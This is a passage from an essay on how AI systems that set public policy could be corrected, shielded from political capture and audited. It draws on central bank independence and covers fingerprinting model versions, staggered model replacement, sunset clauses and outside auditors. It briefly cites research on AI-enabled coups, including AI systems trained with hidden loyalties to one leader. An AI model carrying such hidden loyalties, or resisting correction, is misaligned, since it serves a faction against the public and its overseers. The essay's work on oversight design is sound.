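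Some developers also want their models to accept correction. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) approves of this rule but points out that it does not specify who holds the switch or who decides to use it.

The case for insulating AI policy systems from political leaders centres on who can correct them. "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into a system, and powerful AI that only a few people can use. A system that accepted every correction from the head of government would pose the first danger because it was obedient. The paper's scenarios are still hypothetical, and a coup is far more extreme than a rate cut before an election. Central banks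 provide real evidence of a milder version of the problem, most clearly in Turkey, where the president alone could dismiss governors.

However, the argument for central bank independence does not justify insulating every AI system from political control. Governments delegated interest rate decisions because they were strongly tempted to create surprise inflation. A system that forecasts demand for hospital beds creates little temptation of this kind, so ordinary ministerial control would probably be enough.

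Where the temptation is strong, much of the conflict comes from giving one office the power both to stop a system and to redirect it. A minister, a court or a parliamentary committee could each be able to suspend the system quickly, while changing its objective would require a public vote and a delay. But someone has to decide policy during a suspension, and if that is the minister who ordered it, the minister gains by suspending the system whenever its advice is unwelcome. A better fallback would be the last version parliament approved or, if that version is the problem, a human committee the minister does not control. Katz and Miran's plan for the Fed also tries to increase political accountability without letting a president completely dominate the rate-setting committee.

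### Safeguards

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers and users record every important decision before acting on it, including the standing instructions they give to AI systems. The record would state who made the decision, who objected and what they said. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. A developer could also publish a fingerprint of each version of its model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Someone would still have to check that the model in use matched the published fingerprint.

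Publishing changes would make secret interference much riskier but would do less against a government willing to act openly. Fernández printed her decrees in the official gazette, and Hungary's parliament passed its central bank law in a public vote.

Delay can help against open interference. Hungary's central bank asked in 2012 for its council members' terms to end at different times. An AI policy system might similarly use the median recommendation of five models from different suppliers, with one model due for replacement each year. A new government would then need three years to replace a majority. But Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, in which four members were replaced, suggests that replacing a minority can matter too. Models that share training data might also make the same errors, and urgent security fixes could not wait for a model's scheduled replacement.

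*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless legislators renewed it. This would guarantee regular reviews, but each one would also give the governing majority an opportunity to demand changes from the supplier.

An AI policy system could have instrument independence without goal independence if different bodies controlled its goals and its means. Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes central banks' independence this way in *Central bank independence* and pairs it with "hard accountability". A legislature could set the AI system's objective and the weight of each aim, while a technical agency controlled its training and data. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further and proposes that the public write the principles that AI systems follow.

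This safeguard can fail because training can change both goals and means. A technical agency that retrains a model to forecast better might also change, by accident or on purpose, how the model weighs jobs against inflation. To guard against this, the legislature could publish worked examples, such as the range of acceptable interest rates when inflation is 5% and unemployment is 7%. The agency would have to run every new version of the model on these examples and publish the answers.

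Outside auditors would need access to the model's weights and training data, since the one team without that access in the experiment by Marks and colleagues failed. Auditors inside the institution would be a poor substitute. The Bank for International Settlements recommends that central banks manage their own AI with the "three lines of defence" model, which usually means operating managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. This should catch many honest errors, but all three groups normally work for the same institution. Internal warnings also need someone to act on them, and at Hungary's central bank nobody did for a decade.

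An outside auditor would be open to capture too. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that he would model it on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises, and that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a body would have useful expertise, but if it audited AI policy systems, it would depend on money from the companies that supply them and on the goodwill of the government that uses them.

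Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An auditor of an AI policy system would need at least its own budget, protection from dismissal and a copy of every version. It would also need the legal power to restore the last approved version until the legislature voted on the change.
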